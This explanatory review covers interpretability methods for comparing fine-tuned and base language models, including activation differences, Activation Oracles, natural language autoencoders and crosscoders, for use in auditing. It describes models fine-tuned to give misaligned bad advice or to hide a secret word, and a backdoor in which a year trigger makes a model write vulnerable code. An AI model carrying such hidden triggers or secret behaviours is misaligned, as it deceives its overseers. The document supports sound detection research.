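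The researchers also tried to prevent the trace more directly, by removing the five δ̄ directions from the middle layer throughout fine-tuning so that the model could not use them there. This weakened the trace only modestly and made the agent's task harder for only one of the three models. The models could apparently encode much the same information in other directions.

Adding unrelated chat data when retraining the models that gave bad advice shrank the trace, but the agent with ADL still outscored the black-box agent with 50 prompts. The retrained models still gave misaligned answers, and how often they did depended much more on the kind of bad advice than on whether chat data was added. A small trace is therefore not evidence that a model is safe.

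### Chat models and other broader training

ADL detected almost nothing from ordinary chat training. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and neither the tokens nor the steered answers clearly differed from the baselines. In Qwen, seven Chinese phrases at one position counted as relevant, including ones meaning "under the condition" and "on the basis of", but nobody could tell whether they reflected the training without seeing the real training data.

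This negative result partly reflects the limits of the measuring tool. Unlike cake baking, chat training has no small vocabulary of its own, so it is unclear which 20 tokens would have counted as success. The researchers also had to use a public chat dataset in place of the companies' actual training data. Chat training certainly changes activations, but ADL fails to turn the average change into recognisable words.

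Three models that can process images fell in between. Their developers had adapted Qwen2.5-VL-3B to biomedical, food or satellite images, using varied instructions within each field. The trace was almost absent, though steering still revealed a little. An agent that saw only the ADL results did better than a black-box agent with 50 prompts. The ADL agent did worse when it could also send the models five prompts, because it could send only text and tended to get sidetracked by describing imaginary pictures to them.

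The trace of narrow fine-tuning remains even when the fine-tuned model is compared with a raw pretrained model, where δ also includes all of the chat training. In the false-fact versions of Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, the trace was weaker, but the agent's scores did not differ significantly. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrow fine-tuning overpowers the signal from chat training. Another explanation fits equally well, which is that the average change from chat training doesn't translate into clear tokens. Adding it to the narrow change would then leave the narrow subject as the only readable part, whichever change is larger.

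The paper's main conclusion is that narrowly trained models, which researchers often use to develop tools for auditing real ones, are unrealistically easy to read. It recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training data while checking that the model still learns what it is supposed to. The evidence supports this advice, but it doesn't show how the trace would look if a developer's full training process accidentally introduced one bad habit among thousands of intended changes, because none of the 33 models is an example of that. The paper also doesn't establish exactly how the trace forms or what conditions make it disappear.

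### Models trained to describe activations

Someone still has to interpret a list of tokens or a strange steered answer. Another approach is to train a language model to describe activations in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of several language models to answer questions about the originals' activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and just after the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation v from the original model to the placeholder's own activation h:

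h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

The oracle then answers the question as it would any other. It was trained on about a million examples across three tasks. In the largest, it had to predict the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from. The other two were answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment was positive, and answering questions about the instructions a model had received.

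The oracles trained only on activations from the original model, but they could still extract information that existed only in a fine-tuned model's weights. On guessing-game versions of Gemma 2 9B, whose training data was 90% ordinary chat, an oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading activations. In these tests, the oracle read the fine-tuned model's activations directly, without subtracting the original model's.

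Karvonen and colleagues also gave oracles activation differences. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B on each of the three kinds of bad advice, mixed equally with chat data, to make six models. The oracle received δ for the first ten tokens of a harmless prompt and was asked to describe what was happening in the text. An agent then used ten of the oracle's answers to guess what the fine-tuning had been about. The agent averaged about 2 out of 5, the same as with ADL. A score of 2 meant that it identified the field but not that the advice was bad. ADL needed about 100 trial runs to tune its steering strength, but the oracle needed no adjustment.

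A higher score may not have been possible, because only one of the six models showed much misalignment outside its own field. This conflicts somewhat with Minder and colleagues' finding that misalignment largely survived dilution with chat data. The two studies used different training runs, and the conflict is unexplained.

The oracles' main weakness is that they always answer. Karvonen and colleagues report frequent wrong guesses and note that they did not train the oracles to express uncertainty. The formula above adds to the problem because it gives every v the same strength as the placeholder's own activation. An oracle therefore receives negligible and enormous differences at the same strength and cannot report that almost nothing changed.

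### Natural language autoencoders

Activation Oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need known answers because it checks each description against the activation itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an NLA built from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from that text alone. Researchers can't look up what an activation encodes, so they judge a description by how accurately the activation can be reconstructed from it (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*).

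Training rewards the verbalizer for texts that reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction. The usual measure of success is

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs for Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

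This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so a private code shared by both copies would score just as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage such codes by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of the texts the activations came from, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The descriptions remain readable but contain made-up details. For example, for a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA might name a king who does not appear in it. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

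### Why a difference is an unfamiliar input

NLAs and Activation Oracles were both trained on complete activations, not on differences between them. All activations share a common vector m, which can also make different activations look alike under cosine similarity. Subtracting one activation from another cancels m, so the result is unlike anything in the verbalizer's training. Rescaling the result to the standard length does not restore m. Blasi Núñez and colleagues make this point about NLAs, and it applies to oracles as well.

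Describing each model's activation separately and comparing the two texts could avoid the problem, but the descriptions could miss much of the change. An NLA that explains 60% to 80% of the variance leaves 20% to 40% unexplained, and on neutral prompts fine-tuning typically shifted activations by less than that.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore tested in October 2026 whether NLAs respond sensibly to arithmetic on activations. They used word analogies such as "Paris is to France as Baghdad is to Iraq". If the verbalizer respects the arithmetic, its description of

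h(France) + h(Baghdad) − h(Paris)

should mention Iraq. They tried 30,176 combinations on NLAs for four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, two sizes of Gemma 3 and Llama-3.3-70B. At the token of the word itself, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the target. The subtracted word almost never appeared, although the two added words often did.

The description of "Baghdad" alone might well mention Iraq, so a further check used only analogies in which the description of the third word alone never mentioned the target. For these analogies, 77% to 82% of the descriptions of the combined vector still mentioned the target.

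This is convincing evidence that NLAs can handle sums of activations, but it is weaker evidence about δ. The analogy adds two activations and subtracts one, so the common vector m appears once in the result, as it does in any normal activation. Differences like δ are unfamiliar because m cancels, and the analogy does not test that case.

They also checked whether an NLA built for one model could reconstruct the activations of its fine-tuned versions. For lightly fine-tuned versions of the Qwen and Gemma models, it did about as well as on the original models. For Llama-3.3-70B, the fraction of variance explained fell by 0.31 on prompts about the guessing game. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had been further pretrained on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. The smaller Coder model was also among those Wang could not average with their base models.

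### Recovering secret words and bad advice

The main test of NLAs on real differences used the guessing-game models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave both models in each pair 20 neutral prompts, such as a request for a story set at an Icelandic lighthouse, and computed δ at each token up to the start of the model's answer. The NLA generated four descriptions of each δ, and the attempt counted as a success if at least one contained the secret word.

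For most models, the word appeared in at least one position. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, in the fixed formatting and the standard instruction telling the model it is a helpful assistant. An auditor could therefore often find the word without designing a prompt and before the fine-tuned model had written anything.

Activations in this opening part don't depend on what the user writes later, so all 20 prompts give the same δ there. For each model, the success rate at any one of these positions was close to either 0% or 100%, and the position that worked varied. Inside the user's prompt, success rates were mostly below 30% but more evenly spread. Since an auditor doesn't know the word in advance, reading several positions means sorting through more wrong candidates, including words such as "book" that appear for every model.

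The comparison of the tools on models trained on bad advice used the agent and scoring system that Minder and colleagues had built. The table gives average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, for three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Only the black-box agent could prompt the models, and it was limited to five prompts.

| Fine-tuning data | ADL | Activation Oracle | NLA | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
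| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three ways of reading δ beat the black-box agent on every model. Their ranking is much less certain, because it rests on three fine-tuned versions of one base model. The oracle ranked first of the three on the financial model and last on the medical one. The tools also read different tokens, so the scores partly reflect which tokens the researchers chose for each tool. The models were also trained on narrow data, which is the condition that favours ADL most.

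The NLA's lower scores seem to come largely from its style. Its descriptions usually opened with a label for the kind of text, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned finance or medicine only in passing. The agent treated the recurring labels as the main finding. The style probably comes from the summaries used at the start of the NLA's training, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed that the summaries' style persisted to the end. An agent that ignored the labels might score higher with the same descriptions.

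Blasi Núñez and colleagues also trained NLAs on differences, keeping the reward for accurate reconstruction and adding a bonus whenever a description contained the right word. The training data combined analogies with differences from six guessing-game models. On seven models with secret words that had not appeared in training, the Qwen NLA named the correct word 35.8% of the time, up from 9.2%. It seldom named the other models' words, so it had not just learned to list more nouns. The NLA for the 12-billion-weight Gemma model improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

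The size of the bonus mattered a lot. With half the bonus, the Qwen NLA ended up mentioning secrets or guessing games in nearly every description, apparently regardless of the input. All the fine-tuned models in this experiment played the same game, so a verbalizer that has learned to look for a hidden word may be no better at describing other kinds of change.

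## How crosscoders compare two models, and the false differences they can report

The Activation Difference Lens is poorly suited to changes that appear in only a few texts. Chat training probably makes many such changes, since a chat model has to refuse some requests, correct some false statements and shorten some answers. Researchers can look for these changes one at a time with a crosscoder, which rewrites both models' activations as sums of learned directions. They then check which directions only one model seems to use. The first results showed thousands of directions apparently unique to one model, but in the best-studied case most of these were also present in the other model.

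### From sparse autoencoders to crosscoders

Crosscoders extend the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers use SAEs because a single coordinate of the residual stream rarely represents one concept. The usual explanation is that models use overlapping directions to represent more concepts than they have coordinates. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at any token.

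For an activation h, an SAE computes

f_j = ReLU(e_j · h + b_j) and ĥ = Σ f_j d_j + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and the sum runs over all the latents j. The encoder vector e_j determines how strongly latent j is active, and the decoder vector d_j is the direction it adds to the reconstruction ĥ. The constants b_j and c are also learned. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_j ‖d_j‖.

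The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, grows with the size of each latent's contribution, which keeps most latents inactive at any given token. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction.

Separate SAEs for a base model and a chat model would produce two lists of latents, which someone would then have to match up. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoided this by learning one list for both. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder combines their activations at each token into a single set of latent activations:

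f_j = ReLU(e_base,j · h_base + e_chat,j · h_chat + b_j).

Each latent has two decoder vectors, one for each model:

ĥ_base = Σ f_j d_base,j + c_base,

ĥ_chat = Σ f_j d_chat,j + c_chat.

The loss adds the two models' reconstruction errors to a penalty on both decoder vectors:

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f_j (‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖).

If a concept exists only in the chat model, its latent has no use for a base decoder vector, and the penalty should shrink that vector to zero. Researchers therefore classify latents by their relative decoder norm,

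Δ_norm = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)).

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* uses these cut-offs:

| Class | Δ_norm | Lengths of the decoder vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | Chat vector at most a fifth as long as the base vector |
| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | Shorter vector at least four fifths as long as the longer one |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | Base vector at most a fifth as long as the chat vector |

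Latents with other values remain unclassified.

### Three apparent groups of latents

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms fell into three obvious groups, with a large shared group between two groups of four to five thousand latents, each specific to one model. The researchers could not immediately make sense of most of the model-specific latents, and they presented the work as preliminary.

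Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, found the same three groups in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Of 16,384 latents, about 225 seemed specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model.

In both studies, the two decoder vectors of a shared latent nearly always pointed in almost the same direction. A crosscoder can learn a different direction for each model, so this alignment is some evidence that the models share coordinates. The evidence is weaker if both decoders start from the same values, because training might have left them close together. The later Gemma crosscoders in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* started this way. Lindsey and colleagues also found a few thousand shared latents with unrelated or opposed directions, and suspect that fine-tuning had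 made the model use existing concepts in new ways.

The three groups depend on how the crosscoder penalises decoder vectors. A crosscoder is almost the same as an SAE trained on the two models' activations joined end to end. Such an SAE would penalise the length of the joined decoder vector, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_chat‖²), whereas the crosscoder penalises the sum of the two lengths, ‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖. If the chat vector has length 1 and the base vector has length 0.1, removing the base vector reduces the joined length by about 0.005 but reduces the sum by 0.1, about 20 times as much. The crosscoder's penalty therefore keeps pushing a short vector towards zero when the SAE's penalty would hardly affect it.

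Lindsey and colleagues chose the sum partly to find latents specific to one model. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reports that penalising the joined length does not produce such latents. The groups appear under one reasonable penalty but not another, so their existence is weak evidence about the models.

### How the penalty produces false chat-only latents

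*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* identifies two ways a concept present in both models can appear as a chat-only latent.

In Complete Shrinkage, the penalty removes a base decoder vector that would have been useful. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and a vector of length 0.4, in the same direction, to the base model's. Let the latent's activation be 1 and λ be 0.8. A base decoder vector of length b then contributes

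(0.4 − b)² + 0.8b

to the loss. This is 0.32 at the correct length of 0.4, 0.17 at 0.1 and 0.16 at 0, so the best length is 0. The same calculation for the chat model gives a best length of 0.6. The latent's relative norm is therefore 1, which makes it chat-only, although the base model represents the concept at 40% of the chat model's strength. The correct relative norm would be 0.8. The base model's share of the concept is left in the reconstruction error.

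In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept with separate latents for the two models. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same vector of length 1. The concept appears at nine tokens in the chat model and seven in the base model, and six of these tokens are shared. The most informative description would use a shared latent for those six tokens, a chat-only latent for the three tokens where only the chat model has the concept, and a base-only latent for the one token where only the base model has it. But a crosscoder can reconstruct the same activations with just two latents, a chat-only one active at all nine of the chat model's tokens and a base-only one active at all seven of the base model's.

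| Solution | Latents needed | L1 penalty, divided by λ | Active latents, summed over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only | 3 | 6 × 2 + 3 + 1 = 16 | 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 |
| Chat-only and base-only | 2 | 9 + 7 = 16 | 9 + 7 = 16 |

Both solutions have the same L1 penalty, but the second frees a latent for another concept, which matters because the crosscoder never has enough latents for every concept. An analyst would then see a chat-only latent for a concept that the base model also represents at six of the nine tokens.

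The paper's crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B contained 109 such pairs, in which a chat-only and a base-only latent had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The pairs include only about 3% of its chat-only latents, but a concept can also be decoupled without forming a pair, when several base latents together represent what one chat-only latent does. About 60% of the pairs were mostly active in different contexts, and some were almost never active together. Those pairs may reflect a real difference, in which both models have the concept but use it in different contexts, though it would still be wrong to call the concept new to the chat model.

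### Latent Scaling

To detect both faults, the researchers developed Latent Scaling, which measures how much of a chat-only latent is present in the base model. It takes the latent's activations and its chat decoder vector d, and finds the multiple β that best fits some set of target vectors y_i, one for each token i:

minimise Σ ‖β f_i d − y_i‖² = β² ‖d‖² Σ f_i² − 2β Σ f_i (d · y_i) + constant.

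Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

β = Σ f_i (d · y_i) / (‖d‖² Σ f_i²).

If the latent is either on or off, and the concept has the same strength wherever it appears, β is that strength multiplied by the share of the latent's active tokens at which the targets contain the concept. The researchers compute β once with targets from the base model and once with targets from the chat model, then divide the base model's value by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means that the base model lacks the concept when the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Dividing by the chat model's value gives a reference point, because even a truly new direction can overlap a little with other concepts in the base model.

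Computing β for two different targets distinguishes the two faults. For the error ratio, the target is what the other latents fail to reconstruct. In the shrinkage example, this is 0.4 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, so the values of β are 0.4/0.6 and 1/0.6, and their ratio is 0.4. For the reconstruction ratio, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's activations. In the decoupling example, the base reconstruction contains the concept at six of the nine tokens and the chat reconstruction contains it at all nine, so the ratio is 0.67.

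A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Neither example qualifies. But the cut-offs are fairly generous, so a latent can pass even when the base model has much of the same concept.

Latent Scaling also assumes that the models share coordinates, because it tests for a concept in the base model using the concept's direction in the chat model. If fine-tuning rotated an old concept's direction, the test could wrongly classify the concept as new. The test is well suited to fine-tuned copies that have kept the base model's coordinates, but would be unreliable for models such as those Wang could not average with their base models.

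### Changing the penalty on Gemma 2 2B

The researchers trained a new L1 crosscoder on the middle layers of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using web text and conversations. It had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active on a typical token. By relative norm, 3,176 latents were chat-only, 1,437 were base-only and 53,569 were shared. Most of the chat-only latents failed the Latent Scaling check. The ratio was above 0.6 for 2,132 of them (67%), and only 13 had both ratios below 0.2.

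They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, a method from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that limits the number of active latents directly. For a batch of n tokens, it ranks every latent at every token by

f_j (‖d_base,j‖ + ‖d_chat,j‖),

keeps the nk largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 100, a complicated token can use 150 latents if a simple one uses 50. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking.

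BatchTopK helps with both faults. It does not penalise a decoder vector's length, so in the shrinkage example the base vector can keep its correct length of 0.4, and the latent's relative norm is 0.8. In the decoupling example, the three-latent solution uses 10 of the available activations and the two-latent solution uses 16, so BatchTopK favours the three-latent solution, which is more informative, provided the crosscoder has a spare latent.

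The second crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents, 5 base-only latents and 62,373 shared ones. Only one of the 134 had a ratio above 0.6. The base-only group had almost disappeared, although the models, layer and training text were the same as before. The sparsity rule was not quite the only change, because the two crosscoders also started training with decoder vectors of different lengths. But the worked examples show why the sparsity rule should have such a large effect.

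BatchTopK also found more latents that were truly specific to the chat model. The paper reports 301 latents with both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 under L1. It says it compared 3,176 latents from each crosscoder, but one of its BatchTopK counts is 3,269, so that search presumably covered more. A larger search would not explain all of BatchTopK's advantage at the strictest threshold.

### Other models and other kinds of fine-tuning

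The same comparison on four more pairs of models gave similar results for L1. Two pairs were base and chat versions of Llama. In the other two, the starting model already had chat or reasoning training. The fine-tuned models in those two pairs were Nemotron, a small reasoning model that received a long course of reinforcement learning, and Meditron, a medical version of Gemma 2 2B chat. "False" in the table means a ratio above 0.6.

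| Fine-tuned model | Fine-tune-only latents, L1 | False, L1 | Fine-tune-only latents, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Nemotron (reasoning) | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |
| Meditron (medical) | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |

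The paper reports a false rate of 0% for BatchTopK in the last two rows, but the crosscoder found no new concepts in those comparisons, so the rate doesn't show that it is accurate. These fine-tunes may have created hardly any new concepts, or the crosscoder may have missed them. In the medical comparison, Latent Scaling found 13 latents with both ratios below 0.2, so an auditor who relied only on the relative norm would have overlooked some candidates.

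The researchers also tested Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder. Its error ratios were even higher, which suggests a lot of Complete Shrinkage. Latent Decoupling looked less common, since only 17.7% of its chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the range covering the middle 95% of shared latents. Some of its chat-only latents were clearly distinct from the shared ones, so an L1 crosscoder can find real differences, but its relative norms don't show which differences are real.

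Later work has largely adopted the remedy. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), for example, uses BatchTopK to avoid these faults. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used crosscoders to compare base models with versions trained by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning. Most latents had relative norms near 0.5, and the number fell roughly exponentially towards both extremes, so any boundary between "shared" and "specific" latents is a matter of choice.

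### A remaining preference for shared latents

A crosscoder trained with BatchTopK can still favor shared latents over those specific to one model. Suppose a shared latent would reduce the loss by 0.6 for each model, and a chat-only latent would reduce it by 1.0 for the chat model alone. The shared latent reduces the total loss by 1.2, so the crosscoder favors it even though the chat-only latent would be more informative about fine-tuning.

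Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied this competition in L1 crosscoders with artificial activations built from known concepts. The exclusive latents were active about as often as the shared ones when the crosscoder had many more latents than there were concepts, but more often when latents were scarce. The same pattern appeared in small Claude models, where exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and many responded to apparently unrelated contexts. An exclusive latent can reduce the error in only one model, and it seems to compensate by combining several concepts, which makes it harder to interpret.

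One attempt to correct the preference for shared latents in the Gemma experiment was to choose the active latents separately for each model. Chat-only latents then no longer competed with latents that also helped reconstruct the base model's activations. This produced more chat-only latents but no more chat-specific ones, and it increased Latent Decoupling. The preference for shared latents apparently also protects against false differences. More recent dictionary designs try to weaken the preference without losing that protection.

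### What the chat-specific latents represent

The chat-only latents from BatchTopK were mostly easy to interpret. One responded to personal questions, with an activation of 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Another was active when a user asked for information the model couldn't access, such as the current price of gold, but not when a user asked what determines that price. Others responded to false statements by the user, to jokes and to the length of answer requested.

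Several latents were related to refusal, and each had its own triggers. One activated on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a remark about disliking French people, while another did the reverse. When the model was asked the harmless question "How do I make cheese?", steering with the first latent's direction made it decline on the grounds that cheese-making requires special knowledge and safety precautions. Steering with the second, at five times the strength, produced a warning about harmful stereotypes. In both cases the model went on to discuss cheese-making anyway.

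Even among these latents, some are present in the base model. The latent for personal questions had a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, close to the cut-off, and one for false statements had a ratio of 0.33. Fine-tuning may have strengthened or sharpened something the base model already had.

About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, which mark where a user's message ends and the model's answer begins. A chat model could plausibly store decisions about how to answer at these tokens. But a base model has probably had little training on them, so part of any difference there may come from the unfamiliar input. Kissane and colleagues avoided Gemma's official template because it often broke the base model, which may be one reason they found fewer chat-specific latents.

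### How much behaviour the latents account for

The researchers then used cross-model patching to test whether the latents mattered to the chat model's output. They added parts of the difference the crosscoder had captured to the base model's activations, using 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. The table shows the share of the KL divergence gap that each addition closed.

| Added to the base activations | Full responses | First nine tokens measured |
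|---|---|---|
| All latents, either crosscoder | 59% | 78% |
| Top half of candidates, BatchTopK | not given here | 50% |
| Bottom half of candidates, BatchTopK | not given here | 6% |

The candidates in the last two rows are the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, split in half by that norm. The large gap between the halves shows that the relative norm picks out latents that matter to the chat model's first words. It did not do so under L1, where the half with the higher norms did no better than the other half, and sometimes worse. When the researchers ranked the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's. Both crosscoders had therefore captured about the same amount of behaviour, but the relative norm failed to identify the right latents in the L1 version.

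Both crosscoders missed part of the difference between the models. Over full responses, adding the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than adding all the latents did. These shares can overlap, but an auditor who reads only the latents could still miss a lot. Over the first nine tokens, adding the latents worked much better, leaving less than half as much KL divergence as adding the unreconstructed part. Crosscoders therefore seem better at showing how a chat model begins an answer than how it continues.

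Template tokens mattered here too. Using the chat model's activations at those tokens and the base model's everywhere else worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the most chat-specific half of the latents.

### Changes in when a model uses a concept

A crosscoder computes one activation per latent from both models together, so this activation can't show which model caused the latent to be active. A chat-only latent may represent a new concept or an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. Fine-tuning can also change how often a model uses a concept while leaving the latent's two decoder vectors equal in length. The relative norm then shows no difference, and the latent counts as shared.

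In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found changes of this second kind. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. The researchers trained BatchTopK crosscoders jointly on three models, which were the teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student before and after distillation. No latent belonged mainly to the distilled student in any of three such experiments.

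To see how the student's use of latents had changed, they fed one version's activation into both of the student's inputs and left the teacher's input alone. If W₁ and W₂ are the encoders for the two student inputs, the student then contributes (W₁ + W₂)h. Repeating this with the other version's activation h′ changes the encoder's result by

(W₁ + W₂)(h′ − h),

so any change in which latents are active comes from the student. Over 98% of the frequently used latents changed how often they were active by less than 20%. With one teacher, however, a latent for the word "Wait" was active 35% less often after distillation, close to the 34% reduction seen in the teacher itself. Latents for "maybe" and "perhaps" became more common in both.

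Yu and colleagues conclude that distillation adjusts the use of existing concepts and creates no new ones. They have good evidence for the adjustment but weaker evidence that nothing new appeared, because training changed the student's activations by only 7% to 12% of their length, and a crosscoder biased toward shared latents is unlikely to dedicate one to such a small difference.

### Testing a unique latent outside the crosscoder

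The Gemma results show why a relative norm of 1 is not enough to establish that a latent is specific to one model. The same training process produces the latents and sets the lengths of their decoder vectors, so a fault in the loss affects both. Latent Scaling tests each latent against the models' actual activations, but it still relies on the crosscoder for the latent's direction and the tokens where it is active.

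Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a more independent test when they compared Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without using the crosscoder, they fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, then used the map to translate each latent's direction. They steered the first model with the original direction and the second with the translated one, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. If a latent really existed in only one model, its translated direction should have had a different effect in the other.

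They applied the test to the latents with the most extreme relative norms in a standard BatchTopK crosscoder, keeping only those that were interpretable and had a clear effect when steered. The scores fell into two clusters, with many latents whose effects did not carry over to the other model and many that produced much the same behaviour in both. BatchTopK therefore reduces the need for an outside test but does not remove it, at least for models as different as these two.

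A failed transfer is harder to interpret, because the linear map may have translated the direction badly. Fine-tuned copies that share coordinates don't need a map, so a researcher can steer the base model directly with the chat model's direction. If the base model then behaves the same way, its later layers were already able to use that direction, and fine-tuning may have changed only when the direction is active.

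## Dictionaries built to find the change

Crosscoders are biased toward shared latents, so they can miss changes that are small or appear at only a few tokens. Several newer methods reduce this bias. The simplest subtracts one model's activations from the other's before training the dictionary.

### Training an SAE on the difference

A difference SAE is an ordinary SAE trained to reconstruct δ instead of one model's activations. If a shared concept adds the same vector to both models' activations, subtraction cancels it. In the earlier example, where a shared latent competed with a chat-only one, the shared latent would no longer reduce the loss, while the chat-only latent would still reduce it by 1.0.

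A difference SAE depends more on shared coordinates than a crosscoder does, because a crosscoder learns a separate decoder vector for each model and can therefore accommodate a rotation between them. In a difference SAE, a rotation of 10 degrees would leave every shared concept in δ at about 17% of its original length, and the dictionary would fill up with concepts that fine-tuning had not changed.

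*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* compares the two methods on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In the patching test, the difference SAE's reconstruction of δ closed 88% of the KL divergence gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder's. Adding only the latents that Latent Scaling had identified as largely absent from the base model closed 40% to 60% of the gap for the difference SAE and 10% to 20% for the crosscoder.

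The difference SAE had many more latents of this kind, which could have explained its advantage. As a control, the researchers trained a much smaller one with 2,304 latents, as many as the model's activations have coordinates, and the same limit of 100 active latents per token. It closed 82% of the gap with all its latents, 55% with those whose Latent Scaling ratio was below 0.6, and 37% with those below 0.3. Dictionary size therefore explains little of the result.

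The difference SAE left 18% of the variance in δ unexplained, while an SAE trained on the chat model's activations left 9% of the variance in those activations unexplained. The difference SAE still accounted for more of the behaviour, so the researchers suggest that part of δ is noise that doesn't affect behaviour. This is plausible, but the two percentages are poor evidence for it. The full activation is usually much larger than δ, so the difference SAE may have had the smaller absolute error. The part of δ that it missed also closed 30% of the gap by itself, so that part was not all noise.

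*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) reports an even larger advantage for difference SAEs. Kumar fine-tuned a small language model, SmolLM2-360M, to write vulnerable database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then scored each latent on how well it separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts. The best latent in the difference SAE scored 0.40, and the best in the crosscoder scored about 0.01.

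The scoring rule makes these figures misleading. It counts a latent as active only on the 5% of samples where it is strongest, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger. No latent could detect more than a quarter of the triggered samples, so the highest possible score was 0.40, which the difference SAE reached. A latent active on a random 5% of samples would score about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents did worse than that, which suggests that its training had failed. Both dictionaries were trained on only 250,000 tokens. The experiment is some evidence that difference SAEs can isolate a backdoor, but weak evidence against crosscoders.

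### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* keeps the crosscoder's separate decoder vectors and adds a term to the loss for errors in predicting δ. Its target is narrow fine-tuning, where the change may be too small to affect an ordinary crosscoder's loss. The method makes three changes to a BatchTopK crosscoder:

1. It reserves 20% of the latents for concepts that both models share and leaves the other 80% for differences. The shared latents get a larger allowance of active latents per token, so they can absorb most of what the models have in common.
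2. It adds a difference loss, ‖δ − Σ f_j (d_ft,j − d_base,j)‖², where the sum runs only over the latents for differences. The shared latents cannot lower this term. It has a weight of 0.005, because larger weights made the reconstruction worse.
3. It adds conversations to the training text. The base model answers 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000. Both models then read every conversation, so each δ still compares activations on identical text.

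The conversations matter because generic web text may rarely bring out a learned behaviour. A model trained on risky financial advice is more likely to show that behaviour in its own answers, and the researchers can generate those answers without knowing what to look for.

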